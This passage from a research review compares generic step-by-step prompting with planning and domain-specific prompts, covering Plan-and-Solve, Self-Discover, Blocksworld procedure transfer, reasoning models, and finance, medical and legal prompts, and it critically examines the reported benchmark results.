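Plan-and-Solve needs no examples. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) first examined the errors GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) made when prompted to "think step by step". It failed 46 of 100 GSM8K problems, misunderstanding the problem in 27 cases, leaving out a step in 12, and miscalculating in 7.

"Plan-and-Solve Prompting" gives two replacements for "think step by step". The short version, which would fit any task, begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem" and then has the model carry out the plan step by step. The long version also tells the model to extract the relevant variables and their values, calculate intermediate results, and pay attention to calculation and common sense, which makes it closer to a procedure for word problems.

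| Prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP (easier word problems) | Average of six arithmetic benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 56.4% | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| Extract the variables, then solve step by step | 50.5% | 69.5% | not tested |
| Extract the variables, calculate intermediate results, then solve | 54.8% | 70.8% | not tested |
| Short Plan-and-Solve | 58.2% | 72.0% | 72.9% |
| Long Plan-and-Solve | 59.3% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
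| Worked examples with steps | 58.4% | 80.3% | 77.6% |

The long version came close to the accuracy of worked examples on average. However, telling the model to extract the variables without also asking for a plan lowered accuracy on GSM8K by almost six points. An instruction can therefore name sensible steps and still do worse than the generic phrase.

The errors give some support to the idea that planning prevents omissions. Missing-step errors fell from 12 to 10 with the short instruction and to 7 with the long one, a drop of only five problems at most. Misunderstandings, the largest group, stayed at 26 or 27.

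The comparison also favored the new prompts because Wang and colleagues tried several wordings of them but only one of the generic prompt, which scored 38.9% on AQuA. Three wordings of the long version scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0% on AQuA, and the main results use the 46.0%.

With later models, the advantage of a general plan mostly disappeared. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compares the two prompts on 40 planning tasks. GPT-4o solved 31 with step-by-step prompting, 30 with Plan-and-Solve, and 23 when answering directly. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 25, 26, and 18, respectively. Forty tasks are too few to detect a small difference, but the results give no reason to prefer Plan-and-Solve. Presumably these models already plan when they write out steps.

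### Self-Discover

Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Discover*, had the model write a plan for a specific task. The method starts with 39 general pieces of advice, such as listing key assumptions or breaking a problem into parts. "Let's think step by step" is one of them. The model sees a few unsolved examples of the task and then works in three stages:

1. **Select.** It picks the advice that suits the task.
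2. **Adapt.** It rewrites the advice for the task. For arithmetic, "break the problem into subproblems" might become "calculate each arithmetic operation in order".
3. **Implement.** It turns the advice into a form with a blank for each step, written in JSON, a format that pairs labels with values.

The model then solves each problem by filling in the form. It goes through the three stages once per task, except on the MATH competition problems, where it makes a new plan for every problem.

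In one task, the model had to name the shape drawn by a list of coordinates. With the generic phrase and with Plan-and-Solve, it wrongly concluded that the shape wasn't closed and answered "kite". Following the tailored plan, it listed where each line starts and ends and found that the last line returned to the first point. It then counted seven corners and answered "heptagon".

| Model and benchmark | Step by step | Plan-and-Solve | Self-Discover |
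|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | 60% | 61% | 67% |
| PaLM 2, T4D | 40% | 42% | 69% |
| PaLM 2, MATH | 42% | 49% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4, BIG-Bench Hard | 75% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4, T4D | 52% | 53% | 85% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 71% | 70% | 73% |

To choose an action in T4D, the model has to work out what the characters in a story know or believe. Self-Discover also beat a plan that experts designed for this benchmark.

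The averages for BIG-Bench Hard conceal some large losses. With GPT-4, Self-Discover did better than the generic prompt on 14 of the 23 tasks, equally well on 3 and worse on 6. Some of the largest differences were:

| GPT-4 on BIG-Bench Hard | Direct answering | Step by step | Self-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 54% | 61% | 90% |
| Is this argument valid? | 60% | 60% | 80% |
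| What is wrong with this translation? | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 10% | 92% | 70% |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 24% | 80% | 68% |
| Who is telling the truth? | 15% | 80% | 71% |

The tailored plan did worse than "think step by step" on tasks where the next step is obvious and the difficulty is in carrying out every step correctly. It did better on tasks where the generic phrase leaves open what the model should consider. Self-Discover was given several questions from each task while making the plan, and this extra information about the task may explain part of that gain.

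A model can also follow a wrong plan correctly. Zhou and colleagues checked the plans that PaLM 2 made for 200 MATH problems and found 25 wrong ones. One problem asks how many numbers from 1 to 2005 are multiples of 3 or 4 but not of 12. The plan was to add the 668 multiples of 3 to the 501 multiples of 4, then subtract the 167 multiples of 12, which gives 1,002. But the sum counts each multiple of 12 twice, so the model should have subtracted them twice, to get 835. As *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* points out, the steps that follow from a wrong plan can still be consistent with one another, so the error is hard to notice.

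In 74 of the 99 problems that PaLM 2 got wrong, the plan was correct but the model made an error in carrying it out, so even perfect plans could have corrected at most the other 25 answers.

The form of a plan can matter as much as its content. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (Gunasekara and Ratnayake, 2025) replaced the JSON forms with plans in ordinary language. This raised Llama 3.1 405B's score on MATH from 63.5% to 75.5% and Mistral Large's from 67.5% to 76.5%.

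They also compared one plan per task with one plan per problem. On their reconstruction of T4D, where the problems are all alike, Llama scored 100% with a shared plan and 78.9% with a separate plan in ordinary language for each problem. The shared plan drew on ten example problems, and giving the separate plans five examples raised their score to 86.4%. On the varied tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the two approaches scored almost the same, at 86.6% and 87.3%. A shared plan therefore seems best suited to tasks whose problems are all alike.

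### How much detail to give

*DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) tested how the amount of detail in a prompt affects accuracy. GPT-4 wrote 30 reasoning problems, then produced a moderately detailed version and a vague version of each by removing guidance and constraints.

| Model and added request | Vague | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, none | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 72% | 81% | 90% |
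| GPT-4, Plan-and-Solve | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| o3-mini, none | 34% | 51% | 68% |
| o3-mini, step by step | 45% | 62% | 78% |
| o3-mini, Plan-and-Solve | 42% | 59% | 75% |

Full detail added 23 points to GPT-4's accuracy on the vague problems, and the step-by-step phrase added 12. The gain from detail was 47 points in mathematics, 36 in logic puzzles, 29 in code, 8 in common sense and 2 in decision-making.

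These figures don't measure the effect of planning instructions, because the rewriting changed the questions. Removing a constraint from a mathematics problem can remove information needed for the answer, such as the bond's payment schedule. Each category also had only six problems, nobody checked them by hand, and another model graded the answers. The large difference between mathematics and decision-making is plausible, but the exact figures are not reliable.

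Programming tests show a similar contrast between familiar and specialized work. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-14B much more detailed program descriptions. Its score stayed at about 86% on HumanEval, a benchmark of ordinary Python problems, but rose from 66.7% to 96.7% on programs that run many calculations in parallel. However, GPT-4.1 had written the descriptions from the correct solutions, and the researchers revised them until the model could usually succeed. Someone without the solution could not write such a prompt.

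More detail can also stop helping. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) tested 20 models on filling gaps in stories and news articles. Moderately detailed instructions raised the average quality rating from 3.70 to 3.80 out of 5. A full list of subtasks did no better, at 3.78, and adding worked examples lowered the rating to 3.64.

### When a tailored procedure is worth writing

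A tailored procedure is most useful when every problem needs a step that the model often omits or misjudges. *SciTaRC* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tables in scientific papers, found that models without worked examples failed mainly at turning the question into something they could carry out. A person who knows the field can explain once how to do this, and the model can reuse the explanation for every similar question.

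Someone has to write a domain-specific instruction, test it and revise it when the model changes. The instruction may also impose a worse method than the model would have chosen without it. The bond procedure works well for a two-year bond, but for a 30-year bond with half-yearly coupons, it makes the model discount 60 payments one by one, with a chance of error at each. A standard formula for equal payments gives the price, 1,173.80, in a few operations, and a model that had only the generic prompt might have chosen it.

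A stronger model can help write the plan. When Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B plans written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B's accuracy on sentences with ambiguous pronouns was 52%, compared with 42% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. Someone who knows the subject still has to check such a plan, because the model that follows it may repeat any mistake in every answer.

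## Do prescribed procedures carry over to new problems?

In 2024, language models could follow a procedure given in their prompt on problems about as large as the examples, but their accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Reasoning models have since solved much larger problems of the same kind with no procedure in the prompt. Most of what is known about the earlier models comes from an experiment in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), which compared prompts ranging from "Let's think step by step" to a procedure for one narrow kind of problem.

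### Blocksworld and how a plan is checked

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in automated planning. Lettered blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a hand must rearrange them to reach a goal. The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another, put down the block it holds, or stack that block on another. It holds one block at a time and can only take or stack onto a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top.

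Suppose that B stands on A, C stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B and C on A. This plan works:

| Action | Stacks afterwards, from bottom to top | In the hand |
|---|---|---|
| *(start)* | A–B, C | nothing |
| Unstack B from A | A, C | B |
| Put down B | A, B, C | nothing |
| Pick up A | B, C | A |
| Stack A on B | B–A, C | nothing |
| Pick up C | B–A | C |
| Stack C on A | B–A–C | nothing |

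A program called VAL checks each plan by going through the actions in order, confirming that the rules allow each one at that point, and comparing the final arrangement with the goal. A plan that began with "pick up A" would fail at the first action because B is on top of A. Any valid plan counts, regardless of length.

### Five prompts, from general to narrow

Every prompt gave the rules in nearly the same words as *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning problems for language models. What followed the rules differed:

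1. **For any task.** The phrase "Let's think step by step", with no examples.
2. **For any planning problem.** An explanation of what makes a plan valid, and two solved examples in a proof format. Before each action, the examples list where every block is. They then give the reason the action is allowed and the arrangement that results.
3. **For all of Blocksworld.** Two examples that take every stack apart, put all the blocks on the table, and build the goal from the bottom up. This procedure always works and never needs more than twice as many actions as the shortest plan.
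4. **For building one stack from the table.** Two examples that find the bottom block, which is the one that doesn't have to stand on another, and then add the rest in order.
5. **For alphabetical stacks.** The same task, but only with goals such as A on B, B on C and C on D, so the model just has to move to the next letter.

The last three prompts combine a planning instruction with worked examples, because the examples explain the procedure in general terms as they apply it.

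### Results on the stacking problems

Stechly and colleagues ran all the prompts except the alphabetical one on the same 261 problems. In each problem, all the blocks started on the table, and the goal was a single stack. For comparison, they also tried solved examples that gave only the finished plan.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and problem only | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
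| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Proof format for any planning problem | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Blocksworld examples, plans only | 13.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| Blocksworld procedure | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Stacking examples, plans only | 18.0% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
| Stacking procedure | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

GPT-4 solved only three more problems with the generic phrase than without it. The proof format made the model write far more but did little better, so extra written steps were not enough. The two procedures raised GPT-4's score to more than 50%, while examples without the reasoning left it below 10%.

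The large jump in scores came between text that fits any planning problem and text written for Blocksworld. The narrower stacking procedure raised GPT-4's unprompted score by 55.5 percentage points, and the more general Blocksworld procedure raised it by 47.5. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gains were 21.5 and 18.0 points. Claude 3 Opus scored 12.6 points higher with the general procedure than with the stacking procedure. Given these figures, Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that only the most specific prompt comes near the full improvement is too strong.

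The 51.3% is also evidence of some transfer. Both examples in the Blocksworld prompt start with a stack to take apart, but the test problems had none, so GPT-4 had to omit the first half of the procedure. Larger stacks in the examples may have helped the Blocksworld prompt. Its examples build stacks of three and four blocks, while those in the stacking prompt build stacks of two and three.

A second test supports the claim better. It used each prompt on the whole range of problems the prompt was written for, and written reasoning made a meaningful difference only on the narrowest ranges.

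### Taller stacks

Building a stack of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, because the bottom block stays where it is and the hand picks up and stacks each of the others. A stack of three takes 4 actions and a stack of twenty takes 38. The rule for choosing the next block is always the same, so a model that had learned the procedure should be able to build taller stacks.

Stechly and colleagues tested stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. Accuracy fell steeply with every prompt once the stacks had more than a handful of blocks. An ordinary planning program solved every problem.

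Taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score with the stacking procedure from 40.6% to 24.5% and raised Claude 3 Opus's slightly, from 24.5% to 26.4%. In most cases all five plans were different, so the researchers had to pick one at random. Each of these problems has only one shortest plan, so at most one of the five different plans could have matched it.

### Coins, letters and arithmetic

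The researchers then made longer versions of tasks from the early chain-of-thought studies and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo. In the arithmetic task, the model simplifies expressions such as 6 / (7 − (5)), and every intermediate result is a whole number from 1 to 9.

| Task | Direct answering | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, 1 to 28 people | 56.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
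| Last letters of 1 to 20 words | 10.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
| Last vowels of the words | 5.8% | not tested | 27.0% |
| First letter of the first word, second of the second, and so on | 1.8% | not tested | 26.0% |
| Arithmetic with 1 to 29 operations | 24.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
| The same, with a note that all results have one digit | 45.6% | 42.8% | 69.3% |

The coin procedure carried over well to problems with more people. Its examples involved one to three people, yet accuracy stayed above 90% until there were 31. The model only has to count the flips and say whether the number is odd or even.

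On long lists of words, accuracy dropped to the level of direct answering. The answers still contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues take this as a sign that the examples had changed the form of the answer without teaching the method.

In arithmetic, the generic phrase scored 5.7 points higher than the worked examples. When both prompts included the fact that all results have one digit, the worked examples scored 26.5 points higher than the phrase. Adding the same information about the problem to two prompts can therefore reverse which one performs better.

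### Pattern matching or accumulated errors?

Stechly and colleagues infer that the models matched the new problem to the pattern of the examples and did not learn the procedure. If the models had learned it, accuracy should have held up on taller stacks.

Small errors that add up over a long solution could produce the same decline. To rule this out for arithmetic, the researchers listed all 118 calculations that combine two numbers from 1 to 9 and give a result in the same range (36 sums, 36 differences, 23 products and 23 quotients). Five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, got all of them right, yet GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions.

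This check covers only part of each step. The model also has to find the innermost parentheses and copy the rest of the expression correctly, and even rare mistakes in doing so would add up over 29 operations. The researchers made no comparable check for Blocksworld, where a model must keep track of which blocks it has already used. Accumulated errors could therefore have caused much of the decline.

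Another objection is that two examples are too few. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to hundreds of solved examples. With 70 examples of three to seven blocks, it solved 46.3% of new problems of that size and 36.3% of problems with eight or nine blocks. With one example, it solved 40.0% and 25.6%. With 70 examples of eight or nine blocks, it solved only 18.4% of problems of that size, fewer than with the smaller examples.

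They also fine-tuned a smaller model, Gemini 1.0 S, on problems of three to seven blocks. It solved 96.3% of new problems of that size, 81.6% of those with eight or nine blocks, and 34.2% of those with 8 to 20. The same model solved 67.0% of the 8-to-20-block problems after training on problems of that size. The skill carried over to larger problems, but less well as they grew. The training examples contained finished plans and no reasoning, so these results show learning from solutions rather than from a written procedure.

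The form of the prompt mattered too. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) used examples that show a search, including dead ends, and periodically restate the positions of the blocks. GPT-4 solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems with this prompt and 35% with ordinary chain-of-thought examples. Claude's score rose from 43% to 82%, but the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, improved only from 4% to 5%. With an earlier version of the prompt that did not restate the positions, GPT-4 solved only 45%.

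On three other tasks, examples that wandered randomly to a correct solution worked about as well as examples of searches that people had written. On the puzzle of combining four numbers to make 24, the scores were 70% and 71%. The benefit evidently came more from showing the model how to search and keep track of its position than from expert advice about where to look. The Blocksworld problems followed an earlier test with at most five blocks, so the result does not show that the method works on tall stacks.

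### Reasoning models on the same problems

None of the models in Stechly's experiment was a reasoning model. A few months later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the 600 PlanBench problems with three to five blocks. The model solved 97.8% without examples, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B.

Larger problems remained difficult. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, o1-preview solved 23.6%, mostly those with plans of fewer than 28 actions. On 100 problems with impossible goals, it still wrote a complete plan for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

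*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025) reported that the accuracy of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to nearly zero when puzzles, including a version of Blocksworld, exceeded a certain size. It also found that giving the models an explicit algorithm for solving a puzzle did not help. This is the most direct evidence here on whether a prescribed procedure helps a reasoning model.

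A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that the models may have known the method but failed to write out every move. One of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, takes at least 32,767 moves to solve with 15 disks. When asked for a program that prints the moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models almost always wrote a correct one. The collapse on this puzzle is therefore weak evidence about reasoning. Blocksworld is different because its solutions take far fewer moves, but each move requires a harder choice.

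The next models did much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 45 new Blocksworld problems with 5 to 477 blocks for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The prompt contained the rules, solved examples from two other planning tasks and a short checklist about valid plans, but no procedure for Blocksworld. In a second version, they replaced all the names with random strings so that words like "stack" and "block" couldn't give clues.

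| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Best conventional planning program | 29 | 29 |

In their reasoning traces, the Gemini models often put all the blocks on the table and then built the goal from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had written this procedure into their Blocksworld prompt two years before, but the Gemini models used it on their own.

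Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules and one solved example. In some cases it found the shortest possible plan for a goal with more than 100 blocks. Its reasoning grew steadily, by about 47 tokens for each action in the shortest plan, which suggests that it worked through the moves one at a time. For example, one problem was to put block 3 on block 16, with seven blocks on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16. The hand must first move those ten blocks to the table and then place block 3, which takes 22 actions and so about 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The model was still unreliable, and solved about 58% of the problems in the series with many goal blocks.

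### Procedures the model already knows

The results from 2025 and 2026 show that the failures of 2024 were not a fixed limit of written reasoning, and that models can solve many Blocksworld problems without a prescribed procedure. But none of these later Blocksworld tests compared the same model with and without the procedure, so they do not measure whether it would help on the problems the models still fail.

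They also leave open how well a model can learn an unfamiliar procedure from its prompt. Researchers have used Blocksworld for decades, so the models have very probably read about unstacking and rebuilding many times. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognized Blocksworld even when all the names were random strings.

Familiarity can't explain everything, though. In four other planning tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro never recognized under random names, it solved 134 problems, compared with 141 under the ordinary names. It could evidently apply rules that it knew only from the prompt. Earlier models could barely do this. When Valmeekam and colleagues disguised Blocksworld and gave GPT-4 a translation back to the ordinary terms, it solved only 10% of the problems. But the rules only specify which actions are allowed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to find its own procedure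 for choosing among them.

A tailored procedure may still be useful when the model's own method is poor. In one series, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues placed two of the goal blocks in each starting stack, so that clearing one affected the other. Gemini 3 Pro solved about as many problems as before, but its plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. A prompt that explained how to handle the two blocks together might have shortened the plans, but they did not test one.

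## How do tailored prompts compare with generic ones in finance, medicine, law and programming?

In finance, medicine and law, prompts that spell out an expert's method have sometimes worked better than a plain request to reason step by step, but they have worked worse at least as often. The most consistent gains came from a 2023 programming experiment. Some published improvements look large only because the studies compare the tailored prompt with one that doesn't ask for steps.

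### Workflow diagrams for finance questions

Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues (2025), in *FinCoT*, tested four prompts on 1,032 multiple-choice questions in the style of the exams for chartered financial analysts (CFAs), a professional qualification in investment:

- **Question only.** The model gets no request to reason.
- **Generic steps.** The prompt asks the model to think step by step.
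- **Tagged steps.** The prompt tells the model that it is taking the exam, and that it should put its reasoning and its answer between separate tags.
- **Full FinCoT prompt.** This adds workflow diagrams for nine fields of finance to the tagged prompt, and tells the model to reflect and verify.

To make the diagrams, an AI research agent collected advice on each field from course notes, textbooks and industry guides. People with financial training checked the material. The team then condensed it into a sequence of steps and wrote each sequence in Mermaid, a text notation for flowcharts that a language model can read. This took about two hours per field. Charterholders reviewed the diagrams but did not guarantee their precision. Ethics, the tenth field in the exam, has no diagram.

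The bond diagram starts with purpose and scope, then covers economic conditions, bond features, risk and yield, recommendations, and a review of performance. These are reasonable steps for running a bond portfolio, but they don't include a method for pricing a bond.

The last column of the table shows what happened when the prompt contained only one of the nine diagrams.

| Model | Question only | Generic steps | Tagged steps | Tagged steps and all nine diagrams | Range with a single diagram |
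|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 67.8% | 70.4% | 62.0% | 67.5–69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.7% | 75.7% | 74.5% | 74.2% | 73.3–75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.5% | 80.5% | 78.9–80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 79.4–81.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 88.2% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 87.2% | 86.7–87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.8% | 77.8% | 76.7% | 75.6% | 74.6–77.2% |
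| Fin-R1 (finance model) | 65.7% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 75.8% | 72.9–76.2% |
| DianJin-R1 (finance model) | 78.4% | 67.7% | 68.8% | 79.8% | 55.5–71.8% |
| Fin-o1 (finance model) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.4% | 77.2% | 76.6–79.9% |

Generic steps scored higher than the full prompt on six of the nine models, by 1.3 to 5.8 percentage points. The full prompt scored clearly higher on Qwen3-8B-Base and DianJin-R1, and 0.6 points higher on Fin-R1. Averaged over the nine models, generic steps scored 76.4%, tagged steps 76.8% and the full prompt 77.0%.

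In their abstract, Nitarach and colleagues emphasize that accuracy rose from 63.2% to 80.5% on Qwen3-8B-Base and by ten points on Fin-R1, compared with giving the model the question alone. Generic steps produced 9.4 of the 17.3 points gained on Qwen3-8B-Base and 9.5 of the 10.1 on Fin-R1. On DianJin-R1, the full prompt beat generic steps by 12 points, mostly because generic steps had lowered accuracy by almost 11 points. The full prompt scored only 1.4 points more than the question alone.

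Parts of the text in Nitarach and colleagues' paper don't match its table. They write that generic steps lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 1.46 points and tagged steps lowered it by 0.3, but in the table the two prompts raised it by 6.0 and 4.9 points. The figures in the text match how far the full prompt scored below each of those prompts, so the researchers probably copied the wrong comparison. They also write that the full prompt kept Qwen3-8B's thinking mode at 88.18%, but that was the score with tagged steps. The score with the full prompt was 87.21%. The introduction mentions four models, but the table has nine.

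### Does it matter which diagram the model sees?

In the single-diagram tests, Nitarach and colleagues used the same diagram for every question, so most questions came with a diagram for the wrong field. The economics diagram, for instance, also accompanied questions about derivatives, accounting and ethics.

The choice of diagram made little difference on eight of the nine models, where the best and worst diagrams were at most 3.4 points apart. On Qwen3-8B-Base the gap was 1.8 points, and even the worst diagram scored slightly higher than tagged steps without a diagram. This suggests that most of the gain came from having the model write organized steps rather than from the diagram's specific content.

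A diagram could still help in its own field without raising these totals much. If a field makes up a tenth of the questions and its diagram adds ten points there, the overall score rises by only one point. The prompt with all nine diagrams is a better test, because it includes the right one for every question outside ethics. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 80.5% with this prompt and 80.7% with the best single diagram. But the prompt also includes eight irrelevant diagrams, which may distract a small model. Qwen2.5-7B scored at least 5.5 points lower with all nine diagrams than with any one of them.

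To isolate the effect of the diagrams' content, researchers would have to test each question with a diagram from its own field and one of equal length from another field, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The full FinCoT prompt differs from the tagged one in both its diagrams and its request to verify the answer, so even the two points it added on Qwen3-8B-Base may not come from the diagrams.

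### Shorter answers?

Nitarach and colleagues also report that their prompt shortened the output by a factor of up to 8.9. That figure compares the full prompt with tagged steps on Qwen3-8B-Base, where tagged steps produced unusually long answers. Average output lengths in tokens on four of the models were:

| Model | Question only | Generic steps | Tagged steps | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
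| Qwen2.5-7B | 450 | 480 | 390 | 2,220 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 890 | 310 | 3,420 | 380 |
| Fin-R1 | 880 | 580 | 2,220 | 1,920 |
| DianJin-R1 | 2,180 | 2,280 | 7,200 | 1,600 |

The full prompt gave shorter answers than generic steps on four of the nine models and longer ones on five. It is also much longer itself, at about 1,750 tokens including the question, compared with 90 for generic steps. Nitarach and colleagues take a ratio from GPT-5's prices, under which an output token costs as much as eight input tokens. At that ratio, an answer from Qwen3-8B-Base costs as much as 2,570 input tokens with generic steps, 4,790 with the full prompt and 27,540 with tagged steps.

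Diagrams also don't reliably shorten the output. With single diagrams, Qwen3-8B-Base's average output ranged from 420 tokens (derivatives) to 7,180 (equities), with almost the same accuracy. DianJin-R1 scored lower when its answers were longer. The derivatives diagram led to 5,540 tokens and 71.8% accuracy, and the economics diagram to 12,650 tokens and 55.5%. The limit was 16,384 tokens, so many of the longest answers probably broke off before the model chose an option.

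### Reasoning like a clinician

In medicine, *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) compared a generic prompt with four that imitate the way doctors think. The test used 518 diagnosis questions from the US medical licensing exam, with the answer options removed so that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to name the illness themselves.

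The generic prompt asked for a step-by-step deduction. The other four asked for a particular kind:

- **Differential diagnosis:** list the possible illnesses, then narrow them down.
- **Intuitive reasoning:** match symptoms, signs and test results to the diseases they are associated with.
- **Analytic reasoning:** work out what is going wrong in the patient's body.
- **Bayesian reasoning:** start with a probability for an illness and update it with each finding.

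All five prompts included the same two example cases, each solved in the style of that prompt. In one, an 80-year-old woman becomes short of breath and confused after hip surgery and has tiny spots of bleeding on her chest. The answer is a fat embolism, in which fat from the bone blocks blood vessels. The generic solution lists the main findings and gives the diagnosis. The differential solution first lists six possible causes, then picks fat embolism because of the spots.

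| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic steps | 46% | 76% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Intuitive reasoning | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic reasoning | 40% | 78% |
| Bayesian reasoning | 42% | 72% |

No clinical prompt clearly beat generic step-by-step prompting on either model. The differential diagnosis and analytic reasoning prompts significantly lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy, even though the researchers had developed the prompts by testing them on GPT-3.5 with 95 other questions. In those tests, they noticed that prompts did better when they encouraged step-by-step reasoning without specifying the steps, and when they used one clinical strategy instead of combining several.

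GPT-4 solved 38% of 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* when prompted to reason in generic steps and 34% when prompted to use differential diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance.

The Bayesian prompt may have done badly partly because of its examples. For the hip patient, the solution raises the probability of a fat embolism from 0.05% to 5%, 10% and finally 60%, without explaining any of these numbers. In the other example, the solution raises the probability of Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack, to 5% and then 10%. The last figure, 55%, is for a heart attack instead, yet the final diagnosis is Dressler syndrome. A fairer test of Bayesian reasoning would use real disease frequencies and apply Bayes' rule correctly.

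Savage and colleagues suggest several reasons the clinical prompts didn't help GPT-4. It may not benefit from strategies that help people, it may already have been getting as much as possible out of the case descriptions, or it may have reached its answer some other way and then written it up in the requested style.

A later paper, *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, reuses the five prompts on the same 518 questions, and adds real rare-disease cases, to study how consistent the models' diagnoses are. Another, *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, reports a benefit from a structured prompt on "Diagnosis Please", a series of quiz cases for radiologists. A structured prompt may therefore help with some kinds of diagnosis, even though Savage's four showed no clear benefit.

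### Reasoning like a lawyer

Law schools teach students to analyze a case in a fixed order, often abbreviated to IRAC: identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and draw the conclusion. Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2022), in *Legal Prompting*, introduced prompts based on such schemes. Their fuller study, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2023), compares nine of them with "Let's think step by step".

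The questions came from the Japanese bar exam. The model, text-davinci-003, read one or more articles of law and had to decide whether a statement followed from them. One statement was that a family court may cancel an order for assistance without a request. The article requires a request from one of several listed people, so the answer is no.

The test sets were small, so the results are easier to judge as numbers of correct answers. The table includes IRAC and the two legal schemes that did best:

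| Prompt | 2021 exam (81 questions) | 2022 exam (109 questions) | Both (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 59 | 82 | 141 |
| Issue, rule, application, conclusion | 61 | 77 | 138 |
| Topic, rule, explanation, analysis, counterarguments, conclusion | 65 | 78 | 143 |
| Topic, rule, issues, analysis of cases, conclusion | 63 | 81 | 144 |
| Solved questions from earlier competitions | 62 | 86 | 148 |

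All nine legal schemes beat the generic phrase on the 2021 questions but lost to it on the 2022 questions. Over both years, the best legal scheme answered three more questions correctly than the generic phrase, and IRAC answered three fewer. Giving the model solved questions worked better than any of the schemes. Yu, Quartey and Schilder write in their abstract that legal reasoning prompts such as IRAC gave the best results, but only schemes other than IRAC did so, and only on the 2021 exam.

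Small changes in wording had effects of similar size. With the earlier model text-davinci-002, adding "following" to the direct prompt raised the score on the 2021 questions from 58 to 60. Replacing "the given premise" with a reference to Japanese law lowered it to 57.

The legal prompts may also have failed to make the model reason before it answered. They named the parts of a scheme without explaining them and ended with "True or False?" In the published example of an IRAC response, the model writes "False" first and explains afterwards, so the explanation can't have influenced its answer. The generic phrase had an advantage because the researchers used it in two stages, first having the model write its reasoning and then asking for an answer.

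### Later tests in law

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, used longer and more realistic material, 1,389 official Chinese documents on insider trading. They compared three prompts. The standard one described the task and asked for a complete chain of reasoning. The second added a sequence of steps from legal experts, starting with how the inside information arose and who knew about it, then the trades and the illegal gains, and finally the law and the penalty. In the third, they told the model to design its own sequence of steps and follow it strictly.

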